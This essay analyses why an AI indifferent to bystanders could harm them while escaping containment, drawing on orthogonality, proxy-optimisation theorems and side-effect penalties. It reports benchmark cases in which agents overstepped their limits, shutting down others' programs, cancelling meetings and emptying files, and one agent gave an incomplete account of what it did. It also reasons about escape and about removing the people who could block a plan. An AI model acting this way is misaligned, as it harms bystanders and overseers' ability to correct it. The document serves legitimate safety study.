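# Why an AI that does not care about bystanders might harm them while escaping containment

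## The question, and the terms it needs

Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) have argued for about twenty years that a machine could kill people without hating them. For example, a machine might leave the building where its makers have kept it, and the doors might lock behind it, trapping someone it has nothing against, much as at the end of the film *Ex Machina*. Why would the machine let that happen?

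The usual answer is that the machine had no reason not to. It had something to do outside, so it walked out, and what happened to the person did not affect its choice. This explanation does not require anger, revenge or a wish to rule. If it is right, an AI that shows no malice can still be dangerous to people nearby. But the story about the door rests on several unstated assumptions, some of them doubtful. Examining them requires defining a few of the story's terms first.

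### What the words mean

An optimiser is a system that compares possible plans and picks the one with the best score. Its goal is whatever determines the scores. A route planner, for example, compares roads with the goal of a short journey, and it needs no feelings to do this. A system pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal only because it helps with something else. For the machine in the story, any goal involving doors is instrumental.

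Real AI systems fit the word "optimiser" imperfectly. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tested models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI to see how fully each one used its abilities. Most could estimate the height of a block reasonably well from noisy measurements when that was the whole task, but did much worse when the estimate was one step in a larger task. Those models are old now, but it is still an empirical question whether a particular system compares plans and takes the best one.

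Containment refers to the technical limits intended to keep an AI's actions inside a set environment. For a robot these might be walls and locks, and for a program a computer with no route to the internet. A bystander is a person or organisation that is neither the AI's target nor its operator and has no part in its task, such as a cleaner working late in the building.

### Four attitudes that leave the door locked

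An investigator who finds the cleaner behind a locked door learns very little about the machine, because at least four attitudes would produce the same scene.

A hostile machine, as the term is used here, counts harm to the cleaner as a gain. It would use time or power to lock the cleaner inside on purpose. An indifferent machine gives the cleaner's welfare no weight, for or against. It takes the quickest way out whether that leaves the door locked or open, so the cleaner may walk free even though the machine doesn't care. A machine with weak care would hold the door if that took a second but not if it took a minute. A machine that cares a good deal might still leave the cleaner locked inside if, for example, it is carrying an antidote to forty patients who will die if it stops. It gives the cleaner's welfare heavy weight, but gives the patients' lives more.

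We can describe most of these cases with a care weight, which is how much of its goal an AI would give up to avoid a unit of harm to a person. The care weight is zero for an indifferent AI, negative for a hostile one and slightly positive for one that cares weakly. In the antidote case it may be large, but the task outweighs it. To tell the attitudes apart, an investigator would have to vary how much each action hinders the AI's goal. If holding the door barely hinders it, the weakly caring AI holds the door, while the indifferent one still has no reason to. If locking the door would only hinder the task, the hostile AI is the only one that would lock it.

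*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) makes a similar distinction while criticising the claim that AIs will seize power. An AI might assign far less disvalue to human disempowerment than it should, which Thorstad calls "catastrophic underweighting". Or it might value some other goal so much that an achievable amount of it outweighs the loss to people, which Thorstad calls "rapid swamping". Indifference and weak care are forms of underweighting, and the case of the machine with the antidote is at least similar to swamping. A developer could fix underweighting by raising the care weight, but swamping can return whenever the task has enough at stake.

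People who take these risks seriously disagree about which attitude to expect from an AI. Nate Soares's essay *But why would the AI kill us?* is explicitly about an AI that is truly indifferent. Soares thinks making an AI care even a tiny bit is almost as hard as giving it the right goals. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, replied that there are many plausible ways an AI could come to care a little about the civilisation that made it, and that nobody should be confident of complete indifference.

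### Atoms and ants

The best-known statement of indifference comes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) wrote: "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you ..." Later writers often shorten the wording (Soares has "made of atoms") and nearly always leave out its context. Yudkowsky was describing an AI that already commands molecular nanotechnology, machinery that builds things atom by atom, and could therefore rearrange all the matter in the solar system. Such an AI would not need robot armies or blackmail. The rearrangement would kill everyone unless the AI considered the effects on living things when choosing it.

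So the line applies only to a machine that already has enormous power. A machine that has just escaped from a building has no use for anyone's atoms, so if it harms the cleaner, it must do so for a more ordinary reason.

The physicist Stephen Hawking gave a more ordinary example in a 2015 question-and-answer session on Reddit. A teacher of AI had asked whether it was naive to dismiss the popular image of "evil AI". *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015) reprints his reply: "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence." Hawking added that you probably don't hate ants, but if you run a hydroelectric project and there is an anthill in the valley you are about to flood, "too bad for the ants". He repeated the comparison almost word for word in a passage that appears in the World Economic Forum's *These were Stephen Hawking's last bold predictions on AI, superhumans, and aliens* (2018).

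People often cite the two images together, but the images describe different situations. Yudkowsky's AI has a use for the person it harms, while the ants in Hawking's example are merely in the way of the engineer's project. The engineer is also a slightly odd model of indifference, since most people would step around an ant if it took no effort. Such weak care doesn't stop the engineer from drowning the ants. If the comparison holds, an AI's weak care for people would do little to protect them from a large project.

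### Could something so clever be so callous?

The argument from indifference works only if an AI can become more capable without becoming more moral. One might object that an AI clever enough to plan an escape would also see that leaving someone to die is wrong. Myers and Everett describe a similar unspoken assumption in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, that better performance brings better morals.

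Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the standard case against it, which he called the orthogonality thesis. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, as with the axes of a graph. If one axis is intelligence and the other is final goals, then according to the thesis nearly every point on the graph is a possible mind. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, and that skill can serve any end. A highly intelligent system could have the final goal of counting the grains of sand on Boracay, calculating the decimals of pi, or making paperclips. There are some exceptions, since a very simple system may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that strongly wants to become less intelligent may not stay intelligent for long.

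Part of the support comes from David Hume, who held that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. If Hume was right, a machine could know that the cleaner will die, and even that people call this wrong, and still have no motive to turn back. Bostrom argues that even if some moral beliefs do motivate whoever holds them, the thesis would still hold if high intelligence does not guarantee having those beliefs, or if other desires are strong enough to override them.

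Bostrom also borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except that he doesn't care about pain on any future Tuesday. He will choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on any other day. Parfit thought this irrational, and perhaps it is, but the man may still be an excellent planner. His failing is in what he cares about, so becoming a better planner would not correct it.

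The main philosophical objection to the thesis appeals to objective morality. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), Olle Häggström identifies three things that would have to be true for a superintelligent AI to be forced to act morally. Moral facts would have to exist (moral realism), moral claims would have to be the kind of thing one can believe truly or falsely (moral cognitivism), and grasping a moral truth would have to bring the motivation to act on it (moral internalism). Philosophers dispute all three. Häggström grants that the right combination might hold, and calls it the "Moral Realism Tall Order". Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* considers a different objection, that moral reasoning and intelligence might depend on each other. But skill at moral reasoning could just as well be skill at predicting what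 people will condemn, which would be useful even to an indifferent machine.

The thesis leaves open how likely any of this is. Bostrom states in a footnote that it concerns logical possibility and does not imply that it is easy to give an AI whatever goal one likes. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) has a version closer to engineering practice, which is that training a very capable system does not guarantee that it has any particular final goal, including human welfare. This version doesn't estimate likelihood either. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes writers who defend the modest claim that unfriendly AI is possible and then write as if they had shown it to be likely. The criticism seems fair. Nothing in Hume or Parfit bears on how often real training produces an AI with a care weight of zero.

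Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, goes further, arguing that the thesis does not apply to large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, which learn by predicting human text. People mostly write things their readers will find acceptable, so a model that learns to continue their sentences picks up their values along with their knowledge. If someone asked such a model to design a system that maximises paperclip production, Heylighen argues, it would never propose feeding people into the factory, even if it discovered how to turn living tissue into paperclips, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step.

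Values inherited from human writing may make harm to bystanders rarer, but they don't rule it out. A system that starts from human writing is a long way from a random point on Bostrom's graph. But human writing includes crime novels and histories of massacre, and a model that can continue a kind story can also continue a cruel one. Developers also train these models further by rewarding them for completing tasks, and Heylighen's own paper describes how learning by reward can lead a system to exploit loopholes that its designers never intended. In July 2026, AI agents attacked an uninvolved company, the model-hosting firm Hugging Face.

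### The argument in five premises

With the terms fixed, the argument about the locked door looks like this.

1. The AI's goal omits the person, so harm to the person does not in itself lower a plan's score.
2. Plans that would harm the person are available to the AI.
3. At least one of these plans scores higher than every plan that would leave the person unharmed.
4. The AI picks the plan with the highest score.
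5. Nothing outside the AI stops it from carrying the plan out.

If all five premises hold and the plan goes as expected, the AI harms the person. Premises 3 to 5 are enough by themselves. Premise 1 is included because it makes premise 3 easier to satisfy. If the AI gives no weight to harm, any small advantage will make a harmful plan rank highest. The case of the machine with the antidote has the same result as that of the indifferent one because premise 3 is true of it even though premise 1 is false.

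This argument is much narrower than the ones it usually appears with. Thorstad reproduces a well-known six-premise argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which starts with the feasibility of powerful AI by 2070, moves to AIs seeking power over people, and ends in an existential catastrophe. The five premises above concern one AI and one person, and they don't require anyone to seize power over anyone else.

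Thorstad's central objection still applies to premise 1. Money would help Thorstad reach many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even with no risk of being caught, because other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law also matter to Thorstad. The usefulness of an act does not show that an agent will do it, because the agent may have other values that outweigh the benefit. To suggest that current models have such values, Thorstad uses an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a superintelligence told to find a quick cure for cancer gives every living human tumours to test drugs on them. Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would do this, and it answered that it would not, because its aim was to save lives. This is weak evidence against premise 1, because the model was asked directly about an obvious atrocity, while an agent halfway through a task may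 not be asked anything.

Heylighen objects to Premise 4 on the grounds that a single-minded optimiser is physically impossible. The world offers so many possible sequences of actions that no computer could score them all, even one built from every particle in the universe. Intelligent creatures cope by using many partly conflicting values to narrow the options before they choose. This is a strong objection to the idea of a machine that has foreseen every obstacle to filling the universe with paperclips, but it is weaker against the example of the locked door. A chess program cannot examine every possible game either, and it still picks the best move among those it has looked at. Premise 4 requires only that the AI's shortlist include a harmful plan, although Heylighen could fairly answer that human values may keep such plans off the list.

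Premise 3 can change from true to false and back while the AI stays the same. Bostrom's pi-calculating machine cooperates with people as long as cooperation yields more decimals. Once it expects more decimals from destroying the human species, it does that instead, with the same goal as before. A long record of good behaviour is therefore poor evidence about premise 1 if being helpful was also the best plan throughout. Premise 5 depends on the surroundings too. Containment is one way to make it false. Once a machine is out, only what people can still do from outside, such as unlocking the door or cutting the power, can make it false.

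## How a goal that leaves people out can lead to harm

An indifferent AI harms the cleaner only if a harmful plan scores highest. That plan's lead over the harmless plans can be small, as a short formula shows.

### Scoring two plans

Suppose an AI scores each plan as

p·V − w·d

where p is the chance that the plan succeeds, V is the value the AI places on success, w is the care weight, and d is the harm the AI expects, counted here in deaths. Let V be 1, and give the AI two plans for getting out of the building. Plan A succeeds with probability 0.900 and hurts nobody. Plan B succeeds with probability 0.901 and kills one bystander.

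| Care weight (w) | Score of plan A | Score of plan B | The AI picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.901 | B |
| 0.0005 | 0.900 | 0.9005 | B |
| 0.002 | 0.900 | 0.899 | A |

With a care weight of zero, the AI picks plan B. Over a thousand attempts, that choice would kill a thousand people and gain one extra success. With any care weight above 0.001, the AI would reject plan B.

In general, the AI avoids the harmful plan when w times the extra deaths is larger than V times the extra chance of success. If plan B succeeded with probability 0.950, w would have to be above 0.05. If V were 1,000 and the probabilities in the table were unchanged, w would have to be above 1. Whether a care weight is large enough therefore depends on what the AI stands to gain, which is why Thorstad's "swamping" can happen even to an AI that cares about bystanders.

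The d in the formula is the AI's own estimate, which can be wrong. An AI with a care weight of 0.01, ten times what the example requires, might estimate only a 5% chance that anyone is behind the door. It would then subtract 0.0005 from plan B's score and still choose plan B. If the cleaner is there, the AI would kill them even though it gives some weight to harming bystanders.

The formula doesn't make an indifferent AI prefer harm, either. Suppose the AI has a hundred plans, one of them deadly, and harm is unrelated to the chance of success. It will then choose the deadly plan about one time in a hundred. Indifference is more dangerous than that only if harmful plans tend to be more likely to succeed, and much of the writing on the subject tries to explain why they would be.

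### Wishes that come true

The oldest explanations are stories about wishes. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), retold one of them in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) as a warning about machines. In the story, W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a sergeant major returns from India with a talisman that grants three people three wishes each. His friend wishes for £200. Soon afterwards, an official from the factory where the friend's son works arrives to say that the machinery has killed the son and that the company, while admitting no responsibility, is sending £200 as consolation. The friend wishes for his son to come back, and when a ghost knocks at the door, he uses his third wish to send it away.

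The first wish gives value to the money and leaves out the son, but the paw is a poor model of indifference. In Jacobs's story, a holy man put the spell on it to teach people that interfering with fate brings sorrow, which is closer to hostility. An indifferent paw would probably have produced the £200 in a more ordinary way, such as the repayment of a forgotten debt, because money rarely comes from fatal accidents.

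Wiener thought such tales were about magic that takes words literally, and he added an industrial example. The owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt making bottles that nobody will buy, before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener was partly worried about speed. If a machine acts too fast for people to step in, they need to check beforehand that its goal is "the purpose which we really desire". With a slower machine, the owner could notice the bottles piling up and turn it off.

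Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, replaced the paw with a device that has no mind. The "outcome pump" contains a small time machine that keeps resetting time until a specified outcome occurs. In the essay's example, your mother is in a burning building, and you can't go in after her because you are in a wheelchair. The pump can't take instructions in English, so you show it her photograph and make a reset less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main then explodes, killing her and throwing her body out of the building.

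In Yudkowsky's essay "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes," you ask a machine called the Outcome Pump to get your mother out of a burning building, and it does so by blowing the building up. You could add a rule against explosions, but then she might fall out of a window and break her neck. The pump also has an emergency regret button, with a huge penalty for any future in which someone presses it, but a burning beam crushes you before you can reach it. Yudkowsky argues that each patch prevents one harmful outcome and leaves all the others possible, and concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

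That conclusion seems too strong, because the result depends on how strongly the wish favours one outcome over another. In Yudkowsky's coin example, the pump resets 99% of the time on heads and 1% of the time on tails, so even odds become 99 to 1 in favour of tails. With the same settings for the fire, the pump has a 99% chance of resetting if firefighters carry your mother to the pavement and a 1% chance if an explosion throws her down the street. If a rescue was a thousand times as likely as an explosion before the wish, it is still about ten times as likely with it. The explosion becomes the likely outcome only if the wish favours distance by a factor of more than a thousand. A system that mostly repeats what people usually do resembles the pump on a weak setting, which fits Heylighen's view of language models. The pump's strongest setting is more like a system that searches widely and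 takes the option with the highest score.

In 2024, Yudkowsky added a note to the essay objecting to readers who took it to predict that superintelligent machines would not understand human values. The essay is about how much a goal has to contain, which is a separate matter from what a machine can understand.

### Variables left out of the objective

Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, considers a system that optimises a function of n variables, where the objective depends on only k of them. He writes that the system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and that if people care about one of those variables, the solution may be highly undesirable.

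Suppose a program drives a van and its only objective is to arrive early. The objective leaves out the passengers' comfort, the wear on the tyres and the risk to people crossing the road. Sacrificing each of these could save a few seconds, so the program sacrifices them all until the van can't go any faster. The objective also leaves out the radio's volume, but the program doesn't change it because that would save no time. Russell's "often" matters because a neglected variable goes to an extreme when changing it helps with the objective, and otherwise may not change at all.

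*Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, tests the claim on an AI that makes widgets. The AI can make 10 widgets the conventional way, 15 with an efficient method, or 10,000 by dominating the world's widget industry. An AI that wants as many widgets as possible has a reason to seek ever more control, while one that wants exactly 15 can apparently use the efficient method and leave everything else alone.

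The essay then argues that the modest target is not safe either. Suppose the AI loses points equal to the square of its distance from 15. If v is the number of widgets, its expected score is

−var(v) − (E[v] − 15)²

where E[v] is the average output and var(v) is the variance, a measure of how much the output fluctuates. Doing the job well makes the right-hand term zero. The variance remains, and the AI can reduce it by building spare capacity, taking over its suppliers, or removing people who might interrupt production.

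The algebra is correct, but the possible gain is small. If ordinary management already keeps output within about one widget of the target, the variance is around 1, so perfect control over the whole world could add only one point to the score. A modest care weight would make the harm to bystanders outweigh that gain, but an AI with a care weight of zero would cause the harm for even a fraction of a point.

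In *If We Succeed* (2022), Russell argues that fixed objectives will become untenable in real applications because people can't specify them completely. He proposes building machines that are uncertain about the true objective. For example, a van program that was uncertain how much people mind being frightened at crossings would have a reason to slow down and gather more information.

### Why sharing makes it worse

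*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a formal version of Russell's remark. In its model, a state of the world is a list of L numbers, called attributes, one for each thing a person cares about. The person's utility increases whenever any attribute increases. The attributes can't all increase without limit, because a constraint function that also increases with every attribute must stay at or below zero. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

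The person can act only through a robot. The robot's objective, called the proxy, depends on only J of the L attributes. The robot keeps increasing the proxy until it is as high as the limit allows.

The first theorem is that if this process settles at a final state, every omitted attribute is at its floor. If an omitted attribute were still above its floor, the robot could lower it slightly and use the room this frees under the shared limit to raise an attribute the proxy includes. The proxy would improve, so the state could not have been final.

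Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends videos or posts. The designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the four, and the squares of the four can't add up to more than 100. The designers put only revenue and engagement in the proxy, because these are easier to measure. For illustration, set the floors at zero and start with low revenue and a contented community:

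| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

For a while, the proxy and the true utility rise together, so anyone who checked the system during that time would conclude that it worked. After that, each gain in revenue reduces well-being by more than the gain is worth.

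Here the final loss is mild, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that their first theorem does not by itself imply a bad outcome. Their second theorem gives conditions under which the outcome can be arbitrarily bad. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one attribute omitted from the goal must be able to fall so low that the outcome becomes terrible before the attribute reaches its minimum. Under these conditions, the loss happens whatever optimisation method the robot uses.

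Both results depend on well-being and revenue sharing a limit. If they had separate limits, lowering well-being would free nothing that the robot could use to raise revenue, and the proof would fail at its first step. A bystander is in danger for this reason only if the bystander's safety competes with the AI's goal for something, such as electricity, space in a valley, or the second it takes to hold a door.

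The model also leaves out cases in which attributes support each other. A factory whose objective includes only output still has a reason to protect its workers' health for as long as its output depends on them.

Today's AI agents already face this kind of competition on a small scale. *ClashBench* (Xie, Li et al., 2026) gave 17 language models tasks that required something another task was already using, such as disk space, a graphics processor or a meeting room. In 44.5% of runs, the agent finished its own task and the other task failed. When asked to start a training job, GPT-5.5 shut down the program using the processor and reported only that training was running. Qwen3.8-Max cancelled another team's regular meeting to get a room for a client meeting.

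The benchmark shows that a shared resource can give an agent a reason to wreck somebody else's work while carrying out an ordinary request. The figures don't show how often this happens in ordinary use, because Xie and colleagues built every case around a conflict and gave the agents enough privileges to win it. They also don't show a care weight of zero. Agents did less damage when told to avoid affecting existing tasks, though they did not stop. An agent that gave no weight to either the other tasks or the instruction would have carried on as before.

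### Could things not get better instead?

The harms described so far come from competition. Without competition, it is less obvious why neglect would make anything worse. For example, an AI that ignores a room's temperature might make the room more comfortable just as easily as less comfortable.

The usual reply is that people can live only within narrow conditions. In a room at 17°C, a random change of two degrees may well be welcome, but a change of a hundred degrees in either direction is fatal. People also need many conditions to hold at once. If a huge project alters ten things that human life depends on, and each independently has an even chance of remaining tolerable, the chance that all ten do is 1 in 1,024. The second theorem uses the same idea by assuming that going far enough in any direction ends somewhere impossible or bad.

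This reply is convincing for a project that remakes the planet, but much weaker for a machine that walks out of a building, because its leaving has almost no effect on the air, the food supply or the climate. Most people nearby won't be affected, and a few may benefit, for example if the machine leaves open a door that somebody wanted to use. The reply also depends on conditions being good to begin with. A random change is more likely to help someone already trapped in a fire than someone who is safe.

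Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that, close enough to the starting point, every improvement in the proxy is a real improvement for people if two conditions hold. The proxy must contain the attributes that people currently care about most, relative to how much of the shared limit those attributes use up. The robot must also be efficient, meaning that it never sacrifices an omitted attribute without gaining something for the proxy. For the benefits to continue, someone has to revise the proxy before the robot moves too far, and the robot has to work slowly enough to let them. An AI that its operators can no longer reach would not receive the revision.

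However, a change counts as small only if it is small for the person it affects. Locking one door hardly changes the world, but it may be the largest possible change for a cleaner trapped behind it. We can't conclude from the general argument about narrow conditions that an escaping machine is likely to lock someone in. That depends on details such as where the cleaner is and whether locking the door helps the machine.

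### Penalties for side effects

If designers can't list everything people care about, they might instead discourage an AI from changing things. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, put this on the research agenda by including avoiding negative side effects among its problems. Researchers in this area use "side effect" loosely, for any disruption the designer didn't want, even if it helps with the task.

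Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, begin with two everyday examples. A robot has to cross a room quickly, and a vase stands on the shortest path. Another robot has to make an omelette, and for that it must break eggs. A rule against irreversible actions would save the vase but forbid the omelette. They therefore subtract a penalty from the reward at each step:

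r − β·d

Here r is the reward for the task, d measures how far the state of the world has moved from a baseline, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Walking through the vase saves a few seconds, but the reward for that is smaller than the penalty for breaking the vase. The reward for making the omelette is larger than the penalty for breaking the eggs. The formula has the same structure as the one for the two plans, with β in place of the care weight.

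Their measure of d, relative reachability, is the average loss in how easily the AI can reach each possible state. Ignoring everything else in it, a room with two vases that the robot can break but not mend has four possible states: both whole, only the left whole, only the right whole, and both broken. In the undisturbed room, the robot can reach all four. Once it has broken one vase, it can reach only two, so the penalty is 0.5. If it breaks both, it can reach only one, and the penalty is 0.75. A cruder measure, which depends only on whether the original state is still reachable, gives the same maximum penalty of 1 for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred.

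This measure does not account for welfare. If we replace one vase with the cleaner, who is either alive or dead, killing the cleaner also removes half of the states, so the penalty is 0.5, the same as for the vase. A designer could raise the penalty by describing the cleaner's possible futures in more detail or by giving some states more weight, but would then have to decide what matters, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

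The choice of baseline can also create bad incentives. Krakovna and colleagues built a small simulated sushi restaurant in which a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. If the baseline is the starting state, the eaten sushi counts as a deviation, so the robot takes the dish off the belt to stop the customer from eating it. Another baseline is what would have happened if the robot had never acted. With that baseline, a robot rewarded for rescuing a vase from the belt has an incentive to put the vase back after collecting the reward, because the vase would have broken without the robot. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment removes both incentives, provided the comparison includes delayed effects.

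*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) describes a related measure that penalises the AI for changing how well it could pursue a set of additional goals. Even randomly generated goals led to cautious and effective behaviour in simple grid worlds, according to the thesis *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), probably because breaking things tends to interfere with many goals at once.

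Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model supports the general approach, because any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is a real gain if the robot holds every omitted attribute constant. But they add that holding a large and unknown set of attributes constant is itself a hard problem.

By 2026 researchers were applying these ideas to language-model agents. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) adapted attainable utility preservation by penalising actions that several automated overseers score differently from a cautious default, and by raising the penalty after each failure. *RLVP* (2026) trained agents for system administration and customer service. Agents rewarded only for results learned to do the tasks, but in nearly every episode they broke rules that didn't affect the result, such as a rule to read something before changing it. Adding a penalty for breaking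 the rules almost eliminated the violations while success stayed high. On a harder set of tasks, the penalty cut a small model's harmful actions about sixfold without reducing its success, but that model rarely succeeded at all, so the test could hardly have detected a drop in success.

In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), agents do each other favours, some of which damage the work of an absent team. With an explicit penalty, agents harmed the team in 24.1% of the favours designed as traps, down from 43.9%. But they also granted fewer favours, 70.5% instead of 77.5%, so some of the reduction in harm came from helping less.

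Another approach is to restrict the tools. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes a widely used protocol for connecting models to software. The protocol lets a provider label a tool as read-only or destructive, but the labels are only advisory. The paper also mentions a 2026 system that blocks hard-to-reverse actions.

Unwanted damage is still easy to provoke. In *VeriHarm-Bench*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave four coding agents, including GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5, 150 tasks that looked harmless. In one, the user wants a script that adds the contents of one file to another and can run repeatedly without adding them twice. An agent can achieve this by emptying the first file, which the user never asked it to change. On average, the agents completed 95% of the tasks, but only 37% without causing the specific harm the test checked for. Chen and colleagues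 had searched for such tasks by rewording ordinary requests up to five times until a weaker agent completed the task but caused damage. The 37% therefore comes from tasks chosen because another agent had already caused damage on them, and it doesn't measure how often agents destroy files in everyday use.

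## Harm as a side effect, as a means, and by removing an obstacle

Researchers use "side effects" loosely for harms that can happen for different reasons. A coding agent may empty a user's file because its script works only if the file is empty, and GPT-5.5 shut down another program to free the processor. But a robot that breaks a vase while crossing a room gains nothing from breaking it. The AI may have given no weight to the people affected in each case, but that alone doesn't explain the damage.

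The cleaner could likewise come to harm behind the locked door in four ways. If the door locks automatically as the machine leaves, the cleaner's confinement is a side effect, a result of the plan that does not help it succeed. If the machine takes the cleaner's key card to get out, and the cleaner then can't leave, that is harm as a means, which comes from using a person or their belongings to make the plan work. If the machine locks the cleaner in to prevent a call to security, that is obstacle removal, which is harming someone because they could block the plan. If the door had already jammed and the machine could have opened it but didn't, that is a failure to rescue someone from a danger the machine did not create.

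### Two questions about the plan

Two questions are usually enough to tell whether an AI harmed someone as a side effect, as a means, or to remove an obstacle. The first is whether the plan would have worked if the person had never been there. If it wouldn't have, the AI used the person as a means. If it would have, the second question is whether the plan would also have worked with the person present, unharmed and free to act. If so, the harm was a side effect. If not, the AI was removing an obstacle.

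| What happens | Works if the person was never there? | Works if the person is unharmed and free to act? | Kind of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The door locks automatically behind the machine | Yes | Yes | Side effect |
| The machine locks the cleaner in to prevent a call | Yes | No | Obstacle removal |
| The machine takes the cleaner's key card, the only one in the building | No | Makes no difference | Means |
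| An AI encloses the sun to collect its energy, and people freeze | Yes | Yes | Side effect |
| An AI kills people who could build a rival AI | Yes | No | Obstacle removal |
| An AI uses people's atoms as raw material | Not quite as well | Makes no difference | Means |

The last three rows are standard examples from the debate about AI takeover, and writers often give them together as if they were one argument. In the atoms example, people count as a means because, for an optimiser, a plan "works" without them only if it scores as well, and with slightly less matter it scores slightly lower. But an AI rearranging the whole solar system would lose almost nothing by going without a few billion human bodies, so a small care weight would be enough to save those people.

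The harm to Hawking's ants is a side effect by this test. The ants are "in the way" only in the sense that they live where the water will go. They can't stop the engineer, and the dam would work equally well if they all survived.

The philosopher Jonathan Quong has proposed a question much like the one about absence. *The Scope of the Means Principle*, a paper about his book on defensive force, quotes him as asking whether the act could succeed "in the absence of Y and Y's rightful property", where Y is the person harmed. Including property matters for the key card case because the machine needs the cleaner's card but not the cleaner.

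The paper also discusses a case in which Quong's question gives a strange answer. Archibald and five other people have a deadly virus, and Waldo has enough medicine for either Archibald or the five. Archibald's legs happen to be holding open the door to the room where the five are. Waldo treats the five. He could not have reached them without Archibald, so by this test he has used Archibald as a means. But Archibald dies because the medicine went to the others, not because his legs held the door open. Harm therefore counts as a means only if it comes from the use itself.

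### Leaving someone in danger

Quong's own answer was that Waldo only fails to save Archibald, and doesn't harm him. The line between harming and failing to save can be hard to draw. Philippa Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, distinguished two senses of "allowing" harm. One is declining to interrupt something already under way, such as not warning someone about a trap. The other is removing whatever was holding the harm back, such as pulling out a plug and allowing water to flow. A machine allows harm in the first sense if it walks past a jammed door, and in the second if it takes away the wedge holding a door open. Most people would probably say that the machine that took away the wedge locked the cleaner in.

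A failure to rescue can also serve a plan. *The Scope of the Means Principle* gives another case, in which a runaway trolley is heading for five people and will paralyse them. Billy has slipped on the ice and is sliding into its path, where his body would slow it enough to save the five. Sarah could easily catch him, but she lets him slide so that the trolley will hit him. She uses Billy as much as if she had pushed him. An escaping machine might do the same by leaving the cleaner in a burning room because the rescue will keep the guards busy. "Failure to rescue" describes how the danger began, while the other three terms describe what the harm does for the plan. A death can therefore be both a failure to rescue and a means.

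### The doctrine of double effect

Philosophers have long disputed whether the difference between a means and a side effect matters morally. According to the doctrine of double effect, it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of doing good when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to the same good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces the idea to Thomas Aquinas, who argued in the thirteenth century that you may kill an attacker if you intend only to save your own life. In the usual modern example, one bomber pilot kills civilians to frighten their government into surrender, while another bombs a military target and foresees that the same number of civilians nearby will die. Many people think only the second pilot's action could be permissible.

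Foot, following Jeremy Bentham, called the two attitudes direct and oblique intention. People directly intend their ends and the means to those ends, and they obliquely intend any other effects they foresee. She illustrated the difference with merchants who sold cooking oil they knew to be poisonous. The merchants wanted the money, and the deaths were no part of their plan. Foot then imagined unemployed gravediggers who hand out the same oil because they need the deaths to create orders for graves.

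The merchants are close to a human version of the indifferent AI. Foot says that morality and law would treat both groups as murderers, and that a supporter of the doctrine need not see any moral difference between them. The doctrine excuses a side effect only if the good achieved is large enough to justify it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia article, plausible versions also require the agent to look for less harmful alternatives. An AI with a care weight of zero has no reason to look for them, so "it was only a side effect" would be a poor defence even to people who accept the doctrine.

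Another of Foot's comparisons is more useful in practice. The driver of a runaway tram can steer away from five people on one track towards one person on another. A judge can frame an innocent man and have him executed to stop a mob from killing five hostages. If the person on the track finds a foothold and survives, the driver does not jump down and "brain him with a crowbar." But if the innocent man proves hard to hang, the judge has to find another way to kill him.

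The same holds for a machine. If the cleaner slips out before the door closes automatically, the machine has lost nothing and will keep going. If the machine needed the cleaner to stay silent, it has a reason to chase them. A care weight of zero is enough to explain the chase, though an onlooker would probably conclude that the machine hated the cleaner. Getting out of the way therefore protects people from side effects much better than from obstacle removal. To be safe from obstacle removal, they would have to be unable to interfere, and it would make little sense to advise the people holding the off switch to give it up.

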